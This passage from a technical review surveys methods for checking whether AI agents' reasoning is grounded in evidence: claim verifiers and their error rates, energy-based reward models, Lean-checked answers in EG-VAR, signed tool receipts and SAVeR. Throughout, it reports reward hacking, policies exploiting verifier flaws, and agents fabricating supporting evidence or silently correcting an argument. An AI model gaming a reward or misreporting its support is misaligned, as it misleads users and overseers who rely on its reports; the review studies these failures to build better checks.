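Checking a text part by part catches more errors but also rejects more supported claims. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a system they sell that has at least two models check each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two agree. On summaries of full news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. On claims from Wikipedia, however, it accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while the same component model accepted 88%. In a sample of its errors on the Wikipedia claims, it had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or objected to trivial missing details.

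People who judge a whole text at once also miss local errors. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five judge models to score each sentence of summaries from four benchmarks. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so human labels should follow the lowest sentence score. On two benchmarks, the labels followed the average score more closely than the lowest for all five judges, and on the other two they did so for three of the five. A reviewer checked 78 sentences that all five judges had rejected in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. A verifier can therefore match human labels more closely by overlooking an isolated error.

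Dividing the evidence causes a different problem when a claim depends on more than one piece. Suppose one page dates the Alder to 1931 and another dates the Birch to 1935. Neither page alone supports the claim that the Alder came first, so a verifier that processes them separately should score it near zero. EvidenceRL's anchor helps only if the missing fact is in the patient's history. Yet EvidenceRL prompts the model to link symptoms with examination results and scans, and no single section can support that kind of reasoning.

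### Plans, common knowledge and omissions

Some sentences make no claim about the evidence. The museum page neither supports nor contradicts "I need both dates," for example. EvidenceRL's formula would give a neutral sentence like this half of the grounding reward, whereas the verifier in Gui and colleagues' FaithRL gives it nothing. In the grounding test of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), models answer from a supplied document. The judges may accept statements that need no grounding, but they must decide which statements those are.

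People and models don't always agree on whether a claim is supported. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a person and a judge model labelled answers that were meant to rely on a supplied brief about cities. They disagreed most often about generic remarks, such as that convenience stores stock little fresh produce, which the answering model could have inferred from the brief or recalled.

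Checking each sentence also can't show what the answer left out. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told only that it is clean and renewable but has "some challenges". That answer is almost useless, even though it is fully grounded. The benchmark therefore has a second check, which disqualifies responses that don't properly address the request. This check would disqualify the wind energy answer, but probably not MedAgent-R1's empagliflozin summary, which answered the question but left out the less impressive result. Neither EvidenceRL nor SEVA checks for omissions.

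### Conflicting and mistaken sources

When sources disagree, an evaluator has to judge whether each one supports a claim and whether the response handles the conflict properly. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), an automated committee agreed closely with the majority of human annotators on whether individual documents supported an answer (a kappa of 0.88). It was much less reliable at judging how well a response had handled a conflict, where its kappa with people was 0.41, compared with 0.67 between people. EvidenceRL's rule doesn't address this second question, because it keeps only the strongest score.

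A support check doesn't test whether the source is right. An agent that repeats a misprinted date of 1951 for the Alder passes every verifier described here. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge this and add that well-cited reasoning may look authoritative even when its conclusion is wrong. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested a method for balancing evidence against a model's prior beliefs. Using it, GPT-4o-mini judged 67.1% of claims correctly when the evidence was right and 55.4% when it was wrong.

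### How often verifiers are right

LLM-AggreFact is the main public test of how well a verifier checks claims against a supplied text. Its test set contains 29,320 claims. The headline score is balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of supported claims the verifier accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
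| GPT-4, without special training | 75.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 |
| ThinknCheck-1B | 78.1 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | 79.5 |

Hobbs and Hinson report that the nimble-v4-max figure was the best on the public leaderboard on 15 November 2026. Their own result has a margin of error of about one point, so the top systems are effectively tied. They also chose their system's rules using other claims from the same eleven datasets, which may have raised its score. Scores differ far more between datasets than between systems. GauntletScore reached 90.6 on a dataset that checks reasoning steps, but only 60.0 on ExpertQA, which is hard for every leading system.

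Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. If a training reward like MedAgent-R1's required every claim to pass a verifier with these error rates, and the errors were independent, a summary with three supported claims would pass only 55% of the time. A summary with two supported claims and one fabrication would pass 15% of the time, which would give a policy in training many chances to learn the verifier's mistakes.

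Judging a long response as a whole is harder still. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compared judge models with human ratings of 320 responses. Its published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best overall score, caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 42 of the 252 grounded ones. Accepting every response would have been correct slightly more often than using Gemini's judgments (79% against 76%). GPT-5 caught 46 of the ungrounded responses but wrongly rejected 69 grounded ones. Both models date from 2025, and newer judges may do better.

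Some apparent errors are mistakes in the human labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined disputed summaries from two older datasets. Where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. But the reviewers were two of the paper's authors and could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

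For comparison, human annotators in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) independently compared 300 answers with references and agreed with a kappa of 0.81 overall and 0.69 on questions about common misconceptions. The person and the judge model that labelled the answers about cities agreed with a kappa of 0.685.

An entailment model's confidence can help show which verdicts to trust. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used one to infer which verdict each judge model's written explanation supported. The entailment model agreed with human annotators 83.6% of the time when its highest entailment probability was at least 0.5, and 60.5% of the time otherwise.

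## Learned energy models as scores for reasoning

EvidenceRL's verifier compares an agent's reasoning with one source at a time, so it can miss a conclusion that needs two. An energy model gives one number, the energy $E(x,y)$, to a whole trace $y$ (the reasoning and the answer), given the question and evidence $x$. A low energy means a good fit. The energies also define a probability for each trace:

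$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over every possible trace, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible traces to compute this sum, but it is the same for every trace with the same $x$, so it cancels in the ratio of two traces' probabilities. For example, a trace with an energy of 1 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as one with an energy of 3.

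### Learning energies from pairs

Nobody has to decide what the energy of a particular trace ought to be. Training uses pairs of traces for the same $x$, a good one $y^+$ and a bad one $y^-$, and reduces the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{E(x,y^+) - E(x,y^-)}\right)$$

This is large when the good trace has the higher energy. Each training step pushes the good trace's energy down and the bad trace's energy up with strength $\sigma(E(x,y^+) - E(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ lies between 0 and 1.

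Suppose the good trace reports the museum page on the ferries accurately, the bad one invents a date, and the untrained model has them the wrong way round. If each step moved the energies by exactly this force, the first two steps would go as follows:

| | Energy of accurate trace | Energy of invented trace | Loss | Force of next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| After one step | 0.38 | 1.12 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
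| After two steps | 0.06 | 1.44 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The pushes weaken once the order is right, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. (Real training changes the network's weights, which moves the energies of many traces at once.)

The loss depends only on the difference between the two energies. Adding 100 to every energy for one question would leave the loss unchanged, so an energy of 2 may belong to a good trace on one question and a bad trace on another. An energy trained this way can rank traces for the same question, but it can't be used with a fixed pass mark like the 0.7 in MedAgent-R1's reward. GRPO doesn't need a pass mark, because it compares only attempts at the same question and subtracts their mean score.

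### Rewards as negative energies

Reward models learn from the same kind of pair. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) describes the standard method, in which the model gives each response a reward $r$ and the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$. Training maximizes the probability of the preferences people expressed. Replacing $r$ with $-E$ in this objective gives exactly the loss above. For ranking, an energy model trained on pairs is therefore an ordinary reward model with its sign reversed.

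Reinforcement learning provides a second link. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, start from the usual objective, in which the policy $\pi$ earns a reward but pays a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible policy is

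$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Apart from a constant, the objective equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer. This solution is an energy model with $-r/\beta$ as the energy and the reference policy as the base distribution.

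Suppose the reference policy reports the museum page accurately 20% of the time and invents a date the other 80%, and that accurate reports get a reward of 1 and invented dates get 0. The best policy is then accurate 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

The same arithmetic magnifies a verifier's mistakes. Suppose the reference policy writes fifty honest traces for every trace that exploits a flaw in the verifier, and exploiting it adds 0.2 to the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy still writes about seven honest traces for each exploit, but with $\beta = 0.02$ it writes about 440 exploits for each honest trace. Training usually stops short of this optimum, and GRPO in effect gives each question its own $\beta$ by dividing by the spread of rewards. Even so, a weak penalty makes small errors in the reward matter more.

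At the optimum, traces with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. A reward based only on right answers would therefore not change the proportion of right answers with fabricated support, which makes it harder to explain why fabrication nearly doubled in MedAgent-R1's outcome-trained agent. Perhaps the agent's fabricated attempts, which could rely on memory, were right more often than its grounded ones. Training may also have ended far from the optimum.

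### EORM: reranking solutions to mathematics problems

EORM, an energy model released in May 2025, scores solutions to mathematics problems. A small Transformer encoder processes a problem together with a proposed solution, and a final layer turns the encoder's summary of the text into one number, the energy. A language model writes many solutions to a problem, and the system returns the one with the lowest energy. The language model needs no further training.

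The design rests on an observation about classifiers. A classifier gives each class $k$ a raw score $f_k(y)$, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities:

$$P(k \mid y) = \frac{e^{f_k(y)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(y)}}$$

This is the energy formula with $E_k = -f_k$, so every classifier of this kind already contains energies. EORM produces a single such number and learns it from the pair loss, averaged over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem:

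$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|Y_+|\,|Y_-|} \sum_{y_+ \in Y_+} \sum_{y_- \in Y_-} \log\left(1 + e^{E(y_+) - E(y_-)}\right)$$

Its developers had five language models write 256 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and in MATH, a harder set, and ended up with about 15 million labelled solutions. They give EORM's size as 55 million parameters, less than 1% of a typical reward model. (Their published settings list an internal width of 4,096, which would make it about ten times larger. A width of 768 would fit the stated size.)

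When EORM chose among 256 solutions from Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 63.7% on MATH. The developers also trained versions without any solutions from the model under test. These are the GSM8K results:

| Model that wrote the solutions | No reranking | EORM, model not seen in training | EORM, model seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 38.5% | 75.6% |
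| Mistral 7B | 42.9% | 76.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6% | 76.6% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 90.2% | 92.8% |

The developers conclude that EORM learns general features of correct reasoning. The middle column partly supports this, but it shows no gain for Llama 3 on GSM8K. (Their discussion describes a rise for Llama 3 from 42.9%, but that is Mistral's figure.) The large gaps between the last two columns matter for training agents because a policy's writing changes as it learns, so a fixed energy model used as a reward would gradually end up scoring text unlike anything it was trained on.

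The labels are the main limitation for faithfulness, because a solution counts as good if its final answer is right. In the ferry example, the run that reported the page accurately and the run that invented a date both answered "the Alder", so both would be positive examples, and the loss never compares two positive examples. If all 256 solutions to a problem are right, the problem provides no training signal, just as an all-correct group provides none in GRPO.

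EORM's developers suggest that it may still give a solution whose errors cancel out a higher energy than a sound one, because similar errors also appear in wrong solutions. This is plausible in mathematics, where a mistake usually makes the answer wrong, but less so for an agent like the outcome-trained MedAgent-R1, which often gave right answers with fabricated support. The developers acknowledge that outcome labels may not separate sound reasoning from coincidentally correct answers.

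### Exact rules and a measure of doubt

Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, extend this approach to tasks such as planning a trip, where every step can look reasonable while the whole plan exceeds the budget. Their energy is

$$E(x,y) = \mu_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + \lambda\, E_{\text{constraint}}(x,y)$$

A program with no learned parts computes the constraint term. It checks the plan against fixed rules and adds a penalty that grows with each violation. For travel plans, the rules cover the budget, connections, completeness, preferences and variety.

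The quality term is the average of five energies, each computed by a separate small trainable adapter attached to the same frozen encoder of 149 million parameters. The adapters differ in structure, and each is trained on a different 80% of the training problems. The system uses the standard deviation of the five energies as a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low and the plan breaks no rules, the system accepts the candidate. Otherwise, it requests new candidates and includes the violations as feedback, or abstains if the uncertainty is extreme.

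Four open models wrote eight candidates each for every problem. All figures below are accuracies except for the travel plans, where the score measures rule violations and lower is better:

| How the answer was chosen | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Narrative inference (MuSR) | Travel plans | Code (TACO) | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 92.7% | 56.3% | 0.231 | 46.6% | 58.7% |
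| One answer, no random sampling | 91.8% | 61.2% | 0.098 | 86.4% | 100.0% |
| Majority vote | 97.3% | 64.4% | 0.096 | 36.4% | 56.4% |
| Energy model | 97.0% | 67.7% | 0.046 | 88.6% | 99.9% |
| Best possible choice | 98.5% | 86.1% | 0.028 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The energy model succeeded most clearly on travel plans. On school mathematics, majority voting did as well without a trained scorer. Of the five tasks, MuSR is the most like an agent's, since the question comes with a long text to reason from. The energy model achieved well under half of the possible gain over a random choice there. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, reached 73.5% on MuSR but needed 32 calls per problem.

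Even on travel plans, choosing by the exact rules alone gave the lowest violation score, 0.038, compared with 0.046 for the combined energy and 0.058 for the learned part alone. Adding the learned part to the rules therefore made the choices worse on this measure, although Manchingal and colleagues call the two parts complementary. The learned part may still improve aspects of a plan that no rule covers, since two judge models rated the plans it helped choose above those with the fewest violations.

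The measure of doubt also worked better on some tasks than on others. On travel plans, abstaining on the 40% of problems with the most doubt raised the share of plans without violations from 28.0% to 36.7%. On MuSR, doubt predicted errors slightly worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.44, where chance is 0.5). Five adapters on one encoder probably share many mistakes, and disagreement can't reveal a mistake they all make. Manchingal and colleagues derive an approximate ceiling for such ensembles. If each adapter ranks 60% of pairs correctly and the correlation between adapters is 0.5, the ceiling is only about 61%, however many adapters there are.

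Their tests also show that a learned energy can track features other than quality. On code, the scorer had learned to use a program's formatting to identify which model wrote it, which worked because some models wrote much better code than others. Retraining only the final layers removed this shortcut without lowering accuracy. A scorer trained on GSM8K did worse than random choice on a set of harder mathematics problems (65.6% against 68.4%), which the team attributes to the scorer having learned the format of good answers.

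The labels again measure whether the answer or plan was correct, not whether evidence supports the reasoning. But the constraint term would suit grounding well, because a program can check exactly whether a quotation appears in the cited document, or whether the agent retrieved that document. SEVA's reward had no rule that checked quotations against the cited document.

### What an energy model adds to a reward model

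A score can have all of these advantages without being called an energy. VERITAS and MedAgent-R1 also add separate terms together, and any reward model can have an ensemble. Ordinary reward models can also be small. Those in Pan's *Tiny Reward Models* have 400 million parameters and rival models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety preferences.

A program can also use an energy function to search for a better $y$ instead of choosing one from a list. If $y$ consists of continuous numbers, the program can compute which small change lowers the energy most, make it, and repeat. This doesn't work directly on text, because words are discrete and can't change by small amounts.

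*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) therefore replaces written steps with a series of vectors, $z_1$ to $z_T$. An encoder turns the problem into a vector $h_x$, and a planner then adjusts the series to reduce a learned energy. This energy depends on how well each vector fits the problem, how well neighbouring vectors fit each other, and how smoothly the series changes. A decoder turns the last vector into an answer. Johansson hoped that falling energy would show that the reasoning was making progress.

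Lower energy did not reliably mean better answers. On arithmetic, the final energy was almost uncorrelated with the size of the error ($r = 0.073$), and the planner barely reduced the energy at all. On logic problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, the energy fell steadily during planning, but the score dropped from about 95% when the decoder used $h_x$ directly to about 56% after planning. On a route-finding task, the energy also fell steadily, but every method scored between 0% and 3%.

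Johansson gives a sensible diagnosis. The decoder had been trained only on the encoder's vectors, and the planner supplied vectors unlike them. The energy function had learned to distinguish reference series from disturbed or planned ones, but its training included no information about whether the decoded answer was right. Minimising the energy therefore produced series that scored well but decoded badly, much as in reward hacking.

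However, the logic result may have a simpler cause. Only the first vector starts at $h_x$. The others start as small random numbers, and the decoder reads the last one, so its input was close to noise before planning began. In one of Johansson's plots, the score stays flat over 200 planning steps while the energy falls, which fits this explanation. There is also a problem with the measure, which Johansson defines as the share of clauses satisfied. Random values satisfy 87.5% of clauses of this type, so 56% would be much worse than guessing. The figures make more sense as shares of whole formulas satisfied.

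The arithmetic result is also limited because the model could hardly do arithmetic even without planning, so there was little good performance for the energy to predict. Johansson proposes training the decoder on planned vectors as well, and penalising plans that move far from $h_x$, but reports no results for either. These experiments show that falling energy alone is no evidence of better reasoning, but they used small synthetic problems and no written reasoning, so they don't show that an energy model would fail on an agent's trajectories.

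### Correcting a reward model's scores

Lochab and Zhang used an energy model for something that an ordinary reward model does not provide, a probability distribution over the reward itself. They start from an existing reward model, which summarises a response as a vector $e$ and gives it a score $r$. A small added network then learns a function $f(e,r)$, a negative energy that is high when the score is plausible for that response:

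$$p(r \mid e) = \frac{e^{f(e,r)}}{Z(e)}$$

The added network needs no new human labels. The team trained it on the scores that the reward model had given to its own training responses, after dropping the roughly 25% of pairs where those scores contradicted the human preference. Training adds a little noise to each remaining score and contrasts it with 768 random alternatives. To score a new response, the system normally starts from the original reward and moves it in small steps towards the value that makes $f$ highest.

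The network adds about 3% to the reward model's size. On a benchmark of human preferences about harmlessness, it raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 52.1% to 58.1%, which is a useful gain, but the original reward model was barely better than chance. On a second benchmark, average accuracy rose only from 55.1% to 56.2%, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell by almost three points.

The team then used PPO to train a policy of 1.4 billion parameters against the corrected rewards, with a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The corrected rewards produced higher peak scores from the larger model and delayed reward hacking, but every method eventually showed reward hacking, including averages of several reward models. The advantage of the corrected rewards shrank when the penalty for drifting was strongest. The formula for the best policy would suggest this, since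 a strong penalty limits how much the policy can exploit the reward's errors.

This approach could help with a grounding reward, because a policy that exploits a verifier produces unusual traces with implausibly high scores. However, the added network learns mainly from the reward model's scores. If the reward model consistently gives high scores to irrelevant citations, those scores will look plausible, and the correction will not change them.

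### DiffuseAgent-MI: subtracting an energy from an agent's reward

Lanji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffuseAgent-MI*, put an energy directly into the reward of an agent that answers questions about images with the help of tools. Their aim is causal faithfulness. The energy involves a feature unit $c$, a direction in the internal activations of an image-recognition model that is supposed to correspond to a concept. For an image $v$, it is

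$$E(v,c) = -\log p_0(v) + \lambda\, \ell(v,c)$$

where $p_0(v)$ is the probability of the image under an image generator, and $\ell$ is small when the image strongly activates the unit. The energy steers the generator towards natural-looking images that show the concept. The agent writes a trace $y$ about such an image, a separate verifier gives it a reward $r(y)$, and training aims to raise

$$r(y) - \beta\, E(v,c)$$

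The trace appears only in the first term. The formula subtracts the same amount for every trace about the same image and unit, so the energy can't make a faithful trace score higher than an unfaithful one. The policy doesn't choose the image either. The formula therefore doesn't support Lanji and colleagues' claim that the energy discourages plausible but ungrounded explanations. At most, the energy could help indirectly by changing which images the agent trains on.

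An appendix titled "What the Energy Cannot Do" states that the energy guarantees only that the image stays close to the generator's natural output for the chosen unit, not that the stated reasoning matches the agent's computation. The verifier is supposed to check that match, and it accepts a trace only if the units named in the trace are among the most active ones. The accompanying theorem concludes that the named units caused the reasoning step, but its proof treats active units as causes by definition, even though a unit can be active without affecting the answer.

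The reported figures can't all be right, so the energy's contribution is unknown. Reported accuracy on geometry questions rose from 79.1% to 83.4%, and a score for how well named concepts matched active units rose from 79.0 to 94.7. The 79.0 is for a version with neither the energy nor the verifier, but the ablation study gives what should be the same version a score of 60.4, even though the accuracies are identical. Removing only the energy from the full system gives 71.6, which is lower than the 79.0 reported for the version that also lacks the verifier.

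The team also used a single random seed for all runs. The abstract claims that the method more than doubled the faithfulness score of earlier agents, but even the weakest agent in the comparison scored 51.2, and twice that is more than 100. The references for the theory behind the energy and for the strongest rival agent both have placeholders where their identification numbers should be. DiffuseAgent-MI is therefore very weak evidence that subtracting an energy makes reasoning more faithful.

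### Training an energy on support

A limited search found no model described as an energy model and trained on labels of whether evidence supports a trace. The closest match uses different terms. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) fine-tuned an entailment model on human judgements of whether summaries were faithful to their source documents, then used the resulting classifier to choose among summaries from four systems. Since a classifier's logits are negative energies, this amounts to choosing the summary with the lowest energy, much as EORM chooses solutions. The summaries chosen by the fine-tuned classifier were apparently more faithful than those chosen by the original entailment model, and they lost less overlap with human-written summaries.

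Extending this to agents would mostly require pairs of runs that differ in how well the evidence supports their reasoning, such as the accurate ferry run and the one that invented a date. Verifiers like those in FaithRL could label many such pairs, but their errors would carry over into the energy scores. The scores would also measure only grounding, not causal faithfulness.

Using such an energy as a reward could also favour copying. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* points out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a summary that only repeats that sentence gets a high entailment score. The paper recommends combining entailment with a comparison to a human-written reference, but an agent answering a new question has no such reference.

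## EG-VAR and SAVeR: checking claims before the agent acts on them

Entailment models, judge models and energy models can all wrongly estimate how well a text fits its evidence. Two systems from 2026, EG-VAR and SAVeR, try to catch unsupported claims while the agent is running, without retraining it. EG-VAR, from Ren's *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), labels an answer "verified" only when a proof checker accepts a proof that starts from recorded tool results. SAVeR has a language model audit and repair its own candidate reasoning before the agent acts.

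### From a tool result to a proved answer

EG-VAR uses Lean, a programming language for writing formal statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. Mathematicians use Lean for claims that follow from axioms alone, but an agent's premises come from documents and databases. EG-VAR therefore needs a controlled way for tool results to enter a proof:

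1. Before any question arrives, a curator decides how to read each source. A table tool can establish only what the cells contain. The curator writes rules, called lifts, that turn these facts into statements about the world. One lift might record that the "state" column names the state each row describes.
2. A language model translates the question into a formal goal with a blank for the answer.
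3. A language model acting as the solver requests tool calls. Ordinary program code runs them and adds each result to the proof file as an axiom. The solver can't add axioms, so it can't slip in an invented result.
4. The solver fills in the blank and writes a proof. If the kernel accepts it, the system publishes the answer along with the proof file, which anyone can recheck without running the model. If the kernel rejects it, the solver sees the error message and can try again or call more tools. When its attempts run out, the system abstains.

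One of Ren's examples uses a table about the Spanish Inquisition, which includes these rows:

| Tribunal | Executions in person | Executions in effigy |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba | 17 | 19 |
| Valencia | 2 | 0 |

The question is how many more executions of both kinds there were in Córdoba than in Valencia. The formal goal requires four totals, each with verified evidence, and an answer $n$ that satisfies

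$$n = (a_1 + a_2) - (b_1 + b_2)$$

The solver makes four tool calls, which return 17, 19, 2 and 0. The lifts turn "these cells add up to 17" into a statement about executions in Córdoba, and do the same for the other three results. The solver then enters 34, and Lean confirms the arithmetic. If the solver had left out Valencia and entered 36, the equation would have failed. If it had supplied the 2 without a tool call, the proof would have lacked evidence for that number.

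This example has a small flaw in that the separate audit Ren describes should reject its proof. The proof finishes the arithmetic with the Lean command `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code being correct and adds an axiom that is not on Ren's list of permitted axioms.

### 120 questions, with and without a prepared goal

Ren tested EG-VAR with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 numerical questions from TableBench, a benchmark of questions about tables:

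| Method | Matched the reference answer |
|---|---|
| Table only | 107 (89.2%) |
| Table and tools | 113 (94.2%) |
| Tools with a menu of suitable operations for each table | 114 (95.0%) |
| EG-VAR, goals prepared in advance | 120 (100%) |
| EG-VAR, Sonnet translates the questions | 101 (84.2%) |

The perfect score depends on the prepared goals, which gave EG-VAR an exact version of each question while the other methods had only the English wording. One question was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The reference answer is a date, but Sonnet with tools gave a time of day. The prepared goal specified a date, so EG-VAR could not make that mistake. The two methods differed on five other questions. On several of these, Sonnet counted or averaged the wrong rows, while the goal specified the right ones. An appendix also describes a question from this test on which EG-VAR abstained because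 a lift was missing, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 120 out of 120.

The last row is closer to real use. The system published verified answers to 112 questions and no answer to the other 8. Of the 112 answers, 11 (9.8%) did not match the reference, compared with 5% for Sonnet with the same tools and no proofs. Ren blames mistranslation for only four of the 11 and attributes the rest to ambiguous questions and benchmark errors. Counting only those four gives an error rate of 3.6%, but making the same allowance for the baseline on the question about time would lower its rate to 4.2%. On these questions, proof checking made little difference to how often a published answer was wrong.

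Ren reports a mistranslation rate of 1.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 3.3% for Sonnet. However, Opus attempted only nine questions, all of which Sonnet had failed. The 1.7% figure assumes that Opus would have done as well as Sonnet on the other 111.

### Tables that contradict what the model knows

Ren also overwrote cells so that tables contradicted facts the models had probably learned in training. The extreme changes included giving Egypt a population of 12. The subtle ones were reversals of 10–25%, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa. These are the numbers of answers, out of 20, that agreed with the altered table:

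| Method | Sonnet, extreme | Sonnet, subtle | Haiku, extreme | Haiku, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Tools with menu | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When asked whether Egypt or Yemen had more people, Sonnet looked up both populations, received 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, and answered "Egypt". It did so even when the question began "According to the table below". When Sonnet had tools, all its failures under extreme changes involved country populations. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the table every time it had tools, so EG-VAR could not improve on it. The abstract of a companion paper, *EG-VAR*, gives a baseline range of 80–90% across both models, but that range applies only to Sonnet.

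EG-VAR's own score follows almost directly from its design, because the kernel rejects any answer that conflicts with the recorded cells. It also scored 20 out of 20 on the extreme changes when Sonnet translated the questions. The evidence therefore constrains the published answer, whatever the model would have answered without it. But Sonnet's answer would have been more useful to someone asking about the real Egypt.

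### What the proof does not cover

Like the verifiers in earlier sections, EG-VAR doesn't test whether its source is right, as the Egypt example shows.

The lifts are another source of error, because the kernel treats them as axioms. One language model proposed each lift, another criticised it, and Lean checked only that it was well formed. Ren reviewed acceptance rates and recurring faults but did not correct individual entries. A lift that misreads a column would let the system certify false answers about that table indefinitely.

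The errors that Ren could measure came from translating questions into formal goals. In two cases, the proof was valid but the goal did not match the question. One question asked how many hurricanes occurred in September, and the table's month column held entries such as "September 1979". Sonnet's goal required an exact match with "September", and EG-VAR certified an answer of 9 when the reference answer was 19. In the other case, Sonnet left the country out of the goal for a question about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although it had written in its notes that the country was included.

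Mistranslation is also a problem in mathematics, on a larger scale. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real errors. Newer models do much better. Two models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 that had been rejected, and found translation errors in only four. Ren's tests used older models, so mistranslation may now be rarer.

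A checked proof can also differ from the reasoning that the agent wrote in ordinary language. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a wrong proof that confused the polynomial's roots. When asked to write that argument in Lean, the model corrected the roots without saying so and produced a valid proof, even though the written argument was still wrong. Similarly, the proof in EG-VAR shows that the answer follows from the tool results, but not that the agent's chain of thought is correct.

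### Receipts instead of proofs

Recording tool results where the model can't alter them is useful even without a proof checker. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which program code signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model never sees. A checker then compares the agent's claims with the receipts and flags mismatches, such as when the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three. On responses with deliberately inserted errors, the checker caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, adding less than 15 milliseconds per response.

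The check on inferences is much weaker than a proof. If the agent writes that Alice seems stressed, the checker confirms only that emails from Alice exist. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) applies receipts to actions. Before a reply reaches the user, any claim that the agent changed something must match a receipt from the current turn. The receipts distinguish calls that the system blocked from calls that ran and failed.

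### SAVeR: auditing candidate beliefs

Most agent reasoning is not backed by tables or lifts. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVeR, which works on ordinary written reasoning. SAVeR treats each candidate answer, together with its reasoning, as a "belief" that the agent must check before acting on it or storing it in memory.

Yuan and colleagues reject the common method of choosing the most frequent answer among candidates, because samples from one model often share the same hidden assumption, and a vote then reinforces it. In the ferry example, four runs could all invent the same date.

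There is good evidence that errors cluster. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and compared their wrong answers on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But the models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, so voting did not become less useful overall. Althoubi measured whether answers were correct, not whether evidence supported them.

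SAVeR begins by prompting one model to reason as four "personas", such as one that starts from assumptions and another that starts from evidence. It then selects two of the four candidates to audit, favouring good ones that differ in structure. Their structural features include how large the reasoning steps are, how assumptions enter, and whether the reasoning checks itself. If $q_i$ is the quality of candidate $i$, $\kappa_{ij}$ is the similarity of two candidates, and each has a similarity of 1 with itself, the probability of choosing a pair is proportional to

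$$e^{2(q_i+q_j)}\,(1-\kappa_{ij}^2)$$

When quality is equal, a pair with a similarity of 0.3 is therefore nearly five times as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.9.

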